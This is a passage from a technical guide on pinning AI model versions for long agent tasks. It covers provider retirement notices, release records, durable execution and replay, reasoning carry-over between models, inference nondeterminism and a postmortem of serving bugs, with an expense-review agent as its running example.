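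GPT-5 illustrates that last result. OpenAI published a forty-page report on its safety, with scores for systems called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers of the API could request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't identify that snapshot as the one OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to closing the gap, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it tested the final released snapshot. Some of the figures for dangerous abilities, however, are the highest from several internal versions. And the model name in an API response is still only the provider's word for what it served. If every entry in the expense log reads `claude-sonnet-4-6`, the log is good evidence of what the company asked for and weaker evidence of what it got. (A company can also test the model's behavior itself, though six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read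 that way.)

The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a short code computed from the files, so changing even one number in the weights would change the code. Replicate keeps old versions available under their hashes, so someone who noted the hash during an audit can request exactly that version later. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that immutable versions are practical for a commercial service. An outsider who can't compute the hash still has to trust Replicate to run the files it identifies, but this requires much less trust than relying on a brand name.

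The scorecard's main weakness is that only one person scored the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. This matters more for the five than for the zero, because deciding whether a page "documents" a pinnable identifier takes judgment, while a deliberate search found no exceptions to the zero. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a provider has been changing its models in secret.

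### Notice promised and notice given

Retirement dates are easier to check, because providers publish them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and at least three for image generators and specialized variants such as coding models. Models with "preview" in the name may get much less, for example two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's own list of shutdowns, as of mid-November 2026, mostly matches the policy:

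| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Months promised | Months given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 nano | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT Image 2 | November 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 | 3 | 3 |

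GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are the exception, and they are among the models that customers are most likely to have built into something and forgotten. The technology site Digital Matters pointed out within a week, in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), that the notice was half the promised length and that OpenAI's entry gave no reason. OpenAI's November list gives none either. OpenAI did explain an earlier round of retirements in April, in an email that a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on its developer forum. It said that it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. OpenAI may have had the same motive for the October notice, but its policy allows shorter notice only for safety or compliance.

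The October notice also lists only dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and leaves out the plain name `gpt-4o`, which many customers use in their code. Digital Matters advises these customers to assume that the plain names will stop working on the same day as the snapshots.

The three months' notice for GPT Image 2 met OpenAI's policy, which had changed since August 2026. At that time, the three-month minimum covered only specialized variants of general models. By mid-November, OpenAI had extended it to image generators. The older image models that OpenAI marked for retirement in June got six months' notice.

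Other published dates have also moved. OpenAI first set January 6, 2027 as the last day for customers to start *fine-tuning* jobs, which train a model further on the customer's own examples. It then moved the deadline up to December 15, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Fine-tuned models shut down with the model they are based on, so a company that had trained GPT-4.1 on its old expense decisions would also lose its version in January.

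The lists also contain mistakes. In August OpenAI recorded the speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20` as shut down on July 23, but the November list shows it as in service until January. Developers on the forum had already seen the same model disappear from the list and come back. They also noticed that the April email included a model OpenAI had shut down the month before.

Anthropic gives less notice than OpenAI but also sets a date before which it won't retire a model, usually a year after release. It has kept to those dates. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed earliest dates for five models that it has since retired or scheduled for retirement. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on its earliest date, August 5, and gave the other four between one and two months more. But notice periods have been close to the minimum. Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from November 23 to January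 22.

In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised more than it does now, offering six months' notice and a guaranteed date at least a year out. It guaranteed service for Claude 3.5 Sonnet until June 2025. Anthropic told customers on August 13, 2025 that it would retire the model, and did so on October 28. Anthropic kept to the guaranteed date, but customers who had chosen the model because of the six months' notice got 76 days. A notice period on a website is the provider's current policy, so a company that needs it to last for a whole task should try to get it into a contract.

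Google is less consistent about shutdown dates. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed a release date of February 5, 2025 for `gemini-2.0-flash-001` and a retirement date exactly a year later, which makes planning easy. For the Imagen 4 image models, Tech Dev Notes (2026), a copy of Google's changelog, shows a June 15, 2026 notice of a shutdown on August 17, about two months later. Google has deprecated `gemini-3.1-flash-image` without announcing a shutdown date.

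Providers routinely retire models. Anthropic says it does so to free capacity for new ones, and it lists the drawbacks, including that researchers lose models they are still studying. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again some day, but that won't help an agent whose model is retired when it is halfway through its claims.

### What happens to requests after retirement

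When a provider retires a snapshot, requests for it can fail or go to another model. Failure is better for pinned work, because the expense agent stops, someone looks into it, and no claim is decided by the wrong model. Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error, and Google Cloud typically does the same. OpenAI's standard API no longer accepts requests for a model that has been shut down.

Azure can do either. A customer there creates a *deployment*, which is a named copy of the service running a chosen model version, and sends requests to that name. Microsoft has offered three settings: the deployment can move to a new default version as soon as one is available, move only when its current version expires, or stay on its version and stop working when that version is retired. Only the last is a real pin. With the second, the expense agent's model could change in the middle of the review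 without any change to the agent's code, which mentions only the deployment.

Automatic upgrades can also begin before the retirement date. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a page that tracks such announcements, reports that Microsoft scheduled standard GPT-4o deployments to retire on March 31, 2026, with automatic upgrades starting on March 9. A customer who planned to finish a batch of claims by the end of March could have lost the old model three weeks early.

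Google may be moving toward automatic switching too. On December 1, 2026, it announced retirements and "automatic routing" for its Argon and Gemini 2.5 models, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices. Existing software may keep working. If routing sends requests for an old model name to a newer model, a customer with a pinned task should find out in advance how to turn routing off.

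According to *Model lifecycle* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, customers are not migrated to a new model automatically, and requests fail after the old model's end date. For models that arrived on Bedrock on or after September 7, 2026, AWS publishes an earliest end date and a notice period of either six months or 45 days. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, instead follows OpenAI's own terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models that arrived earlier stay available for at least a year, and customers get at least six months' notice.

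A host can keep serving a model for months after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on November 30, 2026, but Bedrock will serve it until April 8, 2027. Anthropic can raise the price from January 8, 2027. Abraham and Bucknall found a gap of 143 days for Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic retired in April 2026 and Bedrock in September. Bedrock's Canadian region kept the model until November 27.

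A company can't count on moving to Bedrock at the last minute, though. Once a model's notice period has begun, new customers can't start using it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without a request. An expense agent that paused for a three-week summer break could lose access to its model. The six-month notice period also didn't apply everywhere. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, the notice period for Claude 3 Haiku lasted only 34 days, from October 10 to November 13, 2026.

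### Choosing a snapshot for a nine-month task

Two numbers determine how long a customer can rely on a snapshot whose retirement nobody has announced yet. One is the earliest retirement date, if the provider publishes it. The other is the notice period, counted from the day the task starts, because the provider could announce the retirement that same day. The later of the two applies:

served at least until = the later of (earliest retirement date) and (start date + notice period).

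If the provider has already announced a retirement date, that date replaces both.

Suppose the twelve-week expense review, which ran from August 31 to November 20, 2026, used `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for this model was September 29, but 60 days' notice given on the day the review started would have run to October 30, so the company could rely on the model only until then. Anthropic gave notice on September 30 and retired the model on November 30, so the review would have finished on one version by luck. If an employee appealed in December, the company could have rerun her claim on the old model only through an account that was already using it on Bedrock.

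Suppose the company plans a nine-month review from January 4 to October 4, 2027, and no provider announces further retirements before it starts.

| Snapshot | What decides | Served at least until | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | 60 days' notice | March 5, 2027 | 7 months short |
| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | Announced shutdown | April 1, 2027 | 6 months short |
| Any general OpenAI model with no announced shutdown | 6 months' notice | July 4, 2027 | 3 months short |
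| `claude-opus-5-5` | Earliest retirement date | September 22, 2027 | 12 days short |
| `claude-haiku-5-5` | Earliest retirement date | October 7, 2027 | 3 days to spare |
| `claude-fable-5-2` | Earliest retirement date | November 9, 2027 | 36 days to spare |

Claude Haiku 5.5 technically qualifies, but three days leave no room for a late start or a second run of a batch of receipts. Claude Fable 5.2 is the safer choice if it reads receipts well and the company can afford it. Pinning a version also doesn't fix its price. Google, for example, will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, without changing the model's name.

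No general OpenAI model can pass this test, whatever its age, because six months' notice doesn't cover nine months and OpenAI's policy sets no minimum lifetime. After the October notice, a cautious customer might count on only three months. A model that fails the test may still last long enough. Judging by the dates in their names, GPT-5 will have been in service for about 16 months when it shuts down, GPT-5.1 for slightly longer, and GPT-5.4 nano for only about twelve and a half.

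If a customer takes the shortest of these as the likely lifetime, a nine-month task should begin when the snapshot is at most three and a half months old. For a start on January 4, that means a snapshot released on or after about September 20, 2026. This is a rough guide based on a handful of text models, and audio models can be shut down sooner. OpenAI shut down `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06` after 290 days, so even a nine-month task begun on the date in its name would have finished only 17 days before the shutdown.

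A company that accepts this risk can still learn of a shutdown quickly. OpenAI's API lists its models with an optional `shutdown_date` field for each. The expense agent's software can check this field every morning and warn someone if the date falls before the planned end. An empty field means only that OpenAI hasn't set a date. The check is useful even with OpenAI's emails, because those may go to someone who has left the company.

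OpenAI also says that developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. AWS likewise allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. Either could let a task finish if it runs past the shutdown date, but both require the provider's agreement, so a company should settle the terms before the task starts.

### When only self-hosting will do

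Anthropic's earliest retirement dates are a year after release, so even a task that starts on release day is guaranteed no more than twelve months. OpenAI's standard terms guarantee at most six months. Neither company publicly promises to keep a version long enough for an eighteen-month audit, or for a benefits scheme that must be able to rerun a disputed decision two years later. Without a private contract, an organization can be sure of finishing such work on one version only if it holds the weights itself.

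Renting an open model from a host doesn't guarantee that it will stay available there. On March 30, 2027, Bedrock will retire many models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B. Customers can move the same weights to another host, which they can't do with a closed model. But the new host may use a different precision or different sampling code, which could change the expense agent's borderline decisions even though the weights are the same.

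To pin a model fully, the company downloads the weight files and hashes them, much as Replicate does, so that it can later show that nobody has altered them. It also keeps the exact version of the software that runs the model and records the precision and hardware type. It turns off automatic updates and stores a second copy of everything somewhere else. The company can rent the machines, as long as it decides what runs on them.

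The company then has to do the provider's work itself. It needs enough suitable hardware for nine months or more, people who can repair the system when it breaks, and its own safety filters. It also has to find an open model that applies the travel policy well enough, since keeping a poor model for eighteen months would make its mistakes more consistent without reducing them. If no open model is good enough, the company must use a closed one and plan for at least one version change before the work is finished.

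## Keeping a running task on the version it started with

Once a company has found a snapshot that will outlast the work, it still has to make sure every part of the work uses it. A twelve-week task rarely runs as one continuous program. The expense agent stops when a server restarts, when a request fails, and whenever a claim has to wait for a manager. Each time it starts again, it reloads its code, prompts and tool descriptions, any of which the company's programmers may have changed since it last ran.

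Keeping the task on its original version takes five steps:

1. Before the first claim, write a *release record*, which is a stored list of the model, prompts, tools, settings and safeguards that the task runs with.
2. Store the record with the task's own data, where the next software update can't overwrite it.
3. Send every retry and every resumption to the release in the record.
4. When a new release comes out, send only new tasks to it.
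5. Close the old release when its last task ends, but keep the record for appeals.

A *release* here means the whole combination, so rewording the travel policy creates a new release even if the model stays the same.

The company also has to decide what counts as a task. Software for running agents often treats each claim as a separate job, so a claim filed in week eight would go to the newest release and the review would apply two standards. For a batch of similar cases, the company should attach the record of the release to the whole review and have the software look it up there for every claim. It should also keep the old release available until the review ends. If the agent has decided every claim by Friday evening, no job will use the old release over the weekend, but the review may still have a month to run.

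### What the release record holds

The record should cover anything that can affect a decision. For the expense agent, it might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | `claude-sonnet-4-6`, the host (Anthropic's own API) and the API version |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, limit on answer length, any fallback model |
| Instructions | The full system prompt, including the travel policy |
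| Tool schemas | The name, description, and input and output format of every tool |
| Tool code | The build of the currency converter, the duplicate checker and so on |
| Sub-agents | The model and prompt of the helper that reads photographed receipts |
| Automated graders | The model and marking instructions that spot-check one decision in twenty |
| Retrieval index | A dated copy of the past claims that the agent searches, and the model that indexed them |
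| Safeguards | The company's own filters, spending limits and rules on which claims need a person |
| Workflow code | The build that sets the order of the steps |
| Dates and owner | Start, planned end, the snapshot's retirement date, and who can approve a change |

The grader and the retrieval index (the searchable store of documents that an agent draws on) are easy to overlook when a company pins versions. A stricter grader can make an unchanged agent seem to have got worse. The index usually grows during the task, so in week twelve the agent may find precedents that didn't exist in week one. The company can freeze the index, or let it grow and log its date with each decision.

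A running task can also end up using a second model. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the main agent may consult an "advisor" model mid-turn. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that a router, or a fallback after a refusal, can switch models without any change in the customer's code. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), conversations that moved between hosts of Claude could fail on January 23, 2026, and Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between Amazon, Google and its own API until the fix. A company running the task can only note changes to the provider's own safety classifiers that the provider announces.

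Machine-learning teams already keep a similar record in a *model registry*, a catalog that gives each trained model a version number and records where it came from, how it did in tests and whether anyone has approved it for use. But a registry entry usually describes one model, while an agent's behavior depends on more than the model, and a company that rents its model has no weights to register. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* comes closer, because each version is an unchangeable copy of an agent's configuration with a number such as `VERSION$2`. Customers can still rename a version's alias or delete the version, so the release record should hold the number, and somebody should check for running tasks before deleting a version. The release record also links the version to a task, which a catalog of versions doesn't do by itself.

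Anthropic's hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, numbers the versions of its agents in the same way. A program that starts a session with only the agent's name gets the latest version, and one that adds a version number gets that version. In *Managed Agents tutorial*, Nowicki (2026) uses such an agent to sort customer-support tickets. After a new rule in the prompt sends any ticket that mentions API usage to the platform team, the agent sorts only two of five billing tickets correctly, down from four. It gets four right again when the program goes back to version 1. Five tickets are too few to prove much, but the model's name was the same throughout. Anyone with a key to the workspace can create a new version, so Nowicki recommends that live systems always request a specific version number and that any change to this number go through review.

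Pinning the agent version doesn't keep everything in a session the same. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, customers can change a session's tools while it runs without creating a new agent version. The agent's system prompt can't change during a session, but Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how to add later instructions as messages. The record therefore needs a log of these changes alongside the version number.

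### A score of 8

Tool descriptions need particular care, because changing one can reverse a decision even if the model stays the same. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026), from the software company Restate, gives a hypothetical example of a fraud-detection agent. One of its tools scores each transaction, and the tool's description defines the scale as 0 to 10, with higher scores more suspicious. The tool returns 8 for one transaction.

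Before the agent can pass this result to the model, the company updates its software. The new tool is more precise and scores from 0 to 100. When the agent resumes, it fetches the task's history from a database and sends it to the model together with the current tool descriptions. The request now contains two things that don't belong together:

```
tool description:  risk score from 0 to 100   (from the new code)
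tool result:       8                          (from the old history)
```

The model interprets 8 out of 100 to mean that the transaction is nearly clean, so the agent lets it through without a crash or a warning.

Pinning the model would not have helped, because the same weights would have misjudged the transaction in the same way. In a sense the model made no mistake, since 8 out of 100 is a low score. The error came from reading an old result with new instructions. As van Dongen and Guardiani put it, the code is the manual the model uses to interpret the task's history, but companies store and update the code and the history separately.

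Having the tool return "8 out of 10" instead of a bare number could fix this case. A range check wouldn't help, because 8 is valid on both scales. Freezing only the description could cause the opposite error. If the agent kept the old description but called a scoring service that had moved to the new scale, a score of 30 would look alarming when it was only mildly suspicious, though a range check would catch this error. The record therefore needs the tool's code as well as its schema.

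Removing a tool or changing a policy mid-task can do the same kind of damage. If the history mentions a tool that no longer exists, the model may ignore the tool's result or invent a meaning for it. Or suppose a manager agrees in week four that a client dinner may go "up to the limit", which is then $60 a head. If the limit rises to $80 in week five and the agent resumes with the new policy, her approval covers more than she agreed to.

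Van Dongen and Guardiani propose two rules to prevent these problems. A company should never change a release once it is in use, and should install new releases alongside it. Each task should stay on the release it started with, through every retry and wait. New requests go to the latest release. In the expense review, this applies to each new review, not each new claim.

### How a task resumes after a crash

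*Durable execution* is software that records each step of a process so that the process can resume after an interruption. Restate and its competitor Temporal sell it. Their documentation is good evidence of how their products work, but not of how well they work in practice.

Suppose the expense agent is handling a claim for a hotel in Lyon.

1. The agent asks the model what to do first. The model answers that it should look up the hotel's usual rate, and the software writes this answer into a *journal*.
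2. The agent runs the search, and the software records the result, €140 a night.
3. The model decides to refer the claim to a manager. The agent emails her, and the software records the decision and the email.
4. The server crashes. After a timeout, which Temporal sets at ten seconds by default, another machine picks up the task and runs the agent's code again from the beginning with the original claim. This is called *replay*.
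5. Whenever the code reaches a step that is already in the journal, the software supplies the recorded result and skips the step itself. No request goes to the model, and the manager gets no second email.
6. After the last recorded step, the agent works normally again and waits for her reply.

Calling the model again in step 5 would cost money and, worse, might produce a different answer. In an example from Temporal (2025), a travel agent program books flights to Whistler in Canada for a ski trip and then crashes. If it starts over, the model may choose Japan, and somebody has to cancel the flights to Canada. With replay, the program still has its original decision and goes on to look for hotels in Whistler.

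For this to work, the code around the model has to be *deterministic*, meaning that the same recorded answers always lead to the same next step. The model itself can be unpredictable, because its earlier answers are in the journal.

Many agent frameworks instead save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's state at certain points. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, describes a tool that contacts an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the program crashes after sending the email, an agent that resumes from a checkpoint starts again from the first step, while an agent with a journal entry for each action resumes at the database write. Even with a journal, the agent will probably send the email again if the crash comes after the email goes out but before the software records it. Programmers therefore try to make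 such actions harmless to repeat, for example by giving each payment a unique number that the bank will accept only once.

Replay also catches some unwanted changes to the code. In an example from Restate's *Solving durable execution’s immutability problem*, a programmer adds a step to the start of an online shop's checkout to look for a current sale. Orders already in progress don't have this step in their journals, so replay fails and a person has to intervene. Restate reasonably presents this as better than carrying on silently.

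But this check would probably miss the fraud example, because the order of the steps didn't change. The journal holds an 8 where the code expects a score, and the new description enters only with the next live request. An alias causes a similar problem, because replay returns the old model's recorded answers but the next live request goes to whichever model the alias now points to. Durable execution preserves the completed steps, but the company still has to pin everything that affects the remaining ones.

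### Pinned and Auto-Upgrade

In Temporal's terms, a *workflow* is the code that sets the order of a task's steps, and a *worker* is a program that runs it. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* offers two ways to handle workflows that are running when a company releases new code. A *Pinned* workflow runs on the version it started with until it finishes. An *Auto-Upgrade* workflow moves to the new version as the company rolls it out.

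Auto-Upgrade needs extra work from programmers, because the new code has to fit the journals of old tasks. They do this by *patching*, or adding branches so that tasks started before a change follow the old steps and later tasks follow the new ones. The shop could patch its checkout so that only new orders look for a sale. Patches pile up over the years, and removing them takes care.

Long tasks can also upgrade at a planned restart point. Temporal's Continue-as-New feature ends a workflow's current run and starts a fresh one with an empty history, passing on only the data the next run needs. *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* (Chavis, 2026) explains how to combine this with pinning. Each run stays on one version. Temporal sets a flag when a newer version becomes available, and the workflow can then start its next run on that version. Without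 this option, a pinned workflow stays on its old version even when it restarts.

The feature is still experimental. A sleeping workflow doesn't detect the flag until something wakes it. The new version also has to accept the data the old one passes on, or the new run may fail at once.

Temporal recommends these choices:

| Example | Duration | Restarts with an empty history? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
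| Processing an order | Minutes | Not needed | Pinned |
| Subscription billing | Days | No | Auto-Upgrade with patching |
| AI agent or chatbot | Weeks | Yes | Pinned, with upgrades at restart points |
| Customer's account record | Months to years | Yes | Pinned, with upgrades at restart points |
| Compliance audit | Months | No, because it needs its full history | Auto-Upgrade with patching |

An audit is the kind of work that most needs one standard from start to finish, so it seems odd to upgrade it automatically. But the recommendation concerns workflow code. Over several months, programmers will have to fix bugs in that code, and the audit can't shed its history at a restart. Neither reason requires a new model. Everything depends on where the company keeps the model's name:

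```
model = "claude-fable-5-2"          # in the code: a new release can change it
model = task.release_record.model   # with the task: survives new releases
```

With the first line, a programmer who updates the name for new audits also changes the model for every audit in progress. Replay might not detect this, because the order of the steps is the same. With the second line, each audit keeps its model while the code around it changes. If a pinned workflow's code contains an alias, the code will stay the same for months while the model changes.

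The two companies partly disagree about patching. Van Dongen and Guardiani argue that it suits agents badly because the model chooses each step, so programmers can't know where to put the branches. This is a good argument against patching prompts and tool descriptions. For the audit, the company can avoid most of this problem by storing those in the release record too. Programmers then only have to patch the bookkeeping code, which runs in a fixed order. An audit whose prompts were stored in automatically upgraded code could make the same error as the fraud agent.

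Upgrading at restart points is wrong for the expense review if it changes the model, because the standards would change each time the agent restarted after a release. The company could instead run each claim as a short workflow and start it on the version the review began with. Temporal's documentation shows how to start a workflow on a chosen version, although it describes this as a way to test new code.

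### What old releases cost

A company that starts new tasks continuously needs to keep running roughly as many old releases as it puts out during one task. With weekly releases and twelve-week tasks, that is about twelve old releases. Restate gives the example of month-long requests and five incompatible changes a month, which means running five workers at once.

The cost of keeping old releases available depends on the hosting. On a *serverless* platform, which starts a program only when a request arrives, an idle release is a stored file and costs almost nothing. If the company rents servers by the month, every old release takes up capacity even when idle. Temporal Cloud limits a deployment to 100 versions by default. A company that released new code and started twelve-week tasks every day would have about 84 versions in use. With nine-month tasks, it would reach the limit in a little over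 three months, and the next release couldn't pick up any work until someone raised the limit.

Maintenance is probably the greater burden. Old code keeps its security holes, and it may stop working when the company moves a database or changes a password. Restate concedes that there has to be a cutoff after which code is too old to run, and that programmers may have to apply fixes to old releases until then. These fixes need not break the pin. Replacing a library that encrypts network traffic shouldn't change how the agent judges a dinner, so that fix can go into the old release with a note in the record. Replacing the library that reads text from receipts easily could change the judgment, so that fix belongs in a new release.

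The company needs to count the tasks still using a release to know when it can close that release. Temporal calls a version "draining" while pinned workflows are still running on it and "drained" once they have all ended. One forgotten task, such as a claim waiting for an employee who has left, can hold a release open for months. The company may want to keep a copy of a release's code after closing it, to investigate complaints.

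### When a task has to move

Sometimes a task can't stay on the version it started with. The provider may retire the snapshot, a safety patch may override the pin, or the old release may turn out to have a serious bug. The company can then finish the task early, restart it, or move it to another version at a checkpoint.

*Finishing early* works for a batch of cases. If the snapshot will retire three weeks before a claims review ends, the agent can first decide all the claims already in hand. The company then closes the first part of the review, runs later claims on the new model and reports the two periods separately. Not everyone is judged by the same standard, but the change happens on a known date.

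*Restarting* suits a task that has just begun, or a chain whose early choices shape everything after them. One model then does all the work, and Ganz and colleagues found that this can be cheaper than carrying on. Restarting doesn't undo sent emails or payments, so someone has to list these beforehand. Temporal can also rewind a workflow to an earlier step and continue from there on another version.

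*Moving at a checkpoint* suits a long chain that would be expensive to repeat. The company picks a moment when nothing is half done, and the old model writes a handover for its successor. For one claim, it might look like this:

```
claim:       2217
settled:     hotel bill matches the booking; rate within policy
open:        $86 taxi fare has no receipt
done:        emailed employee on November 3; do not send again
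risk score:  8, on a scale from 0 to 10
approval:    manager approved dinner up to $60 a head
```

Fixed fields like these carried over well between models in Goyal and Ray's experiment. The handover gives the scale next to the score and the amount next to the approval, because the new release may define both differently. The company should also pass on the full history and have the handover written before the retirement date.

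Before the switch, the company needs to test the new model as it would any other new version. It may also need to change some settings. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests that turn reasoning off, which some older models allow. It is also more likely than its predecessors to stop and ask a question instead of making an assumption, so an expense agent that runs overnight could wait hours for an answer because no one is at work. After the switch, the company adds the new release and the time of the switch to the record and leaves the old entry unchanged.

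### What the new model can't read

A written handover is important partly because the old model's hidden reasoning often won't carry over, although the visible messages and tool results will, since they are ordinary text. Current models reason at length before they answer, and providers return this reasoning only in encrypted form, for customers to send back with the next request.

At OpenAI, reasoning carries over only within a model family. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna belong to the same family, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't. Even within a family, OpenAI removes the reasoning if the customer switches to a less capable model. At Anthropic, whether reasoning carries over depends on the two models involved. Every Claude model can read reasoning from `claude-sonnet-4-6`, so an expense agent that moved from that model to Claude Fable 5.2 would lose none of its reasoning. If it moved back, the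 older model couldn't read the reasoning Fable 5.2 had added. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, but that reasoning becomes readable again if the task returns to Fable 5.1 and the customer has kept the full history.

In all these cases the request still succeeds, but the new model answers without the old model's reasoning, much as the fraud agent carried on with a misread score. If the old model worked out why a hotel bill was suspicious but left the explanation out of its visible messages, the new one has to work it out again and may miss it. Both companies list what they removed in the `input_transformations` part of the response, which the agent's software should log.

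A task can also lose its reasoning when it changes hosts, even if the snapshot stays the same. Reasoning from four recent Claude models works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. A company that moved a task from Anthropic's API to Amazon Bedrock to keep using its pinned model could therefore lose the reasoning.

Both providers introduced these restrictions to make *distillation* (training another model on a model's outputs) harder, but one of the restrictions also protects running tasks. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model produced its reasoning, and by default it returns an error if they aren't. If the fraud agent had run on that model and sent its reasoning back, the new tool description should have stopped it with an error. Customers can choose to have the API drop the reasoning and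 continue, but this removes the protection. A help article from Anthropic, also called *Preserved thinking*, describes dropping the reasoning as a stopgap, because the model may write a lot more to make up for the missing reasoning.

Other kinds of state affect the cost or the company's records more than the decisions. A *prompt cache* stores the computation for the start of a request, which makes resending the same text cheaper. Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each model, so the first request after a switch costs full price even if the text is identical. The cache also expires, according to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, so it will already be gone for a claim that has waited a week for a manager.

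Stored conversations can be a bigger problem. OpenAI lets a program continue from an earlier response by giving its ID, but by default it keeps responses for only 30 days. A claim that waited six weeks could lose its history this way even if the model didn't change. OpenAI's separate conversation objects don't have this limit. OpenAI can also compress a long history into a shorter item, but that item is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so it can't serve as the written handover. If the program requests the compression explicitly, the result also leaves out any tools the program added during the conversation. The company should keep its own readable copy of every message, tool result and decision.

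## Checking whether a pinned model has changed

A release record can prove that every expense claim went to `claude-sonnet-4-6`, but the serving stack behind that name could still have changed during the twelve weeks, on purpose or by accident. A customer can look for such changes by repeatedly sending the same test requests and comparing the answers. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the customer first has to find out how much variation is normal.

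### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests often get different answers, even at a temperature of zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

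All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once two answers differ by one token, the model has different text to continue from, so the answers can differ more as they go on.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1, because adding 10²⁰ first rounds away the 0.1. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the chip may split up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. The scores for an expense claim therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server. This rarely matters unless two tokens have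 almost the same score.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. With this *batch-invariant* code, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of two batch-invariant versions took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the usual software. A different chip or software version could still change the answers. A company that runs its own model can accept the delay to make its decisions repeatable, but a customer of a hosted service has to use whatever the provider runs.

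Most of this variation is harmless for the expense agent, because two differently worded explanations can lead to the same decision. But an agent that reasons for several thousand tokens before deciding has many chances to diverge, so it could approve a borderline dinner expense on one run and reject it on another.

The company can measure how much the agent's decisions vary by chance by running 200 old claims through it several times in the first week. Suppose two runs usually disagree on about 2% of the claims, or four. Six disagreements in a later run would be weak evidence of a change, since chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five. Ten would be worth investigating, because ten or more would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

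### Faults behind unchanged names

In August and September 2025, customers complained that Claude's answers had become worse, although the model names had not changed. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in its serving stack, which *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes in detail.

| Fault | Effect | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fixes on September 4, the last by September 18 |
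| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 |
| Dropped tokens | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

At first the routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Some customers were affected more than others, because once a request went to the wrong server, the rest of the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock the share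 of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%. Two companies that had pinned the same model on different hosts could therefore have been affected to very different degrees.

The dropped tokens were the hardest to explain. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so different steps could give different tokens the highest score. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem. Its engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top-scoring tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

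McAllister gives reasons why Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs. The evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed contradictory, and nobody connected the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's server change.

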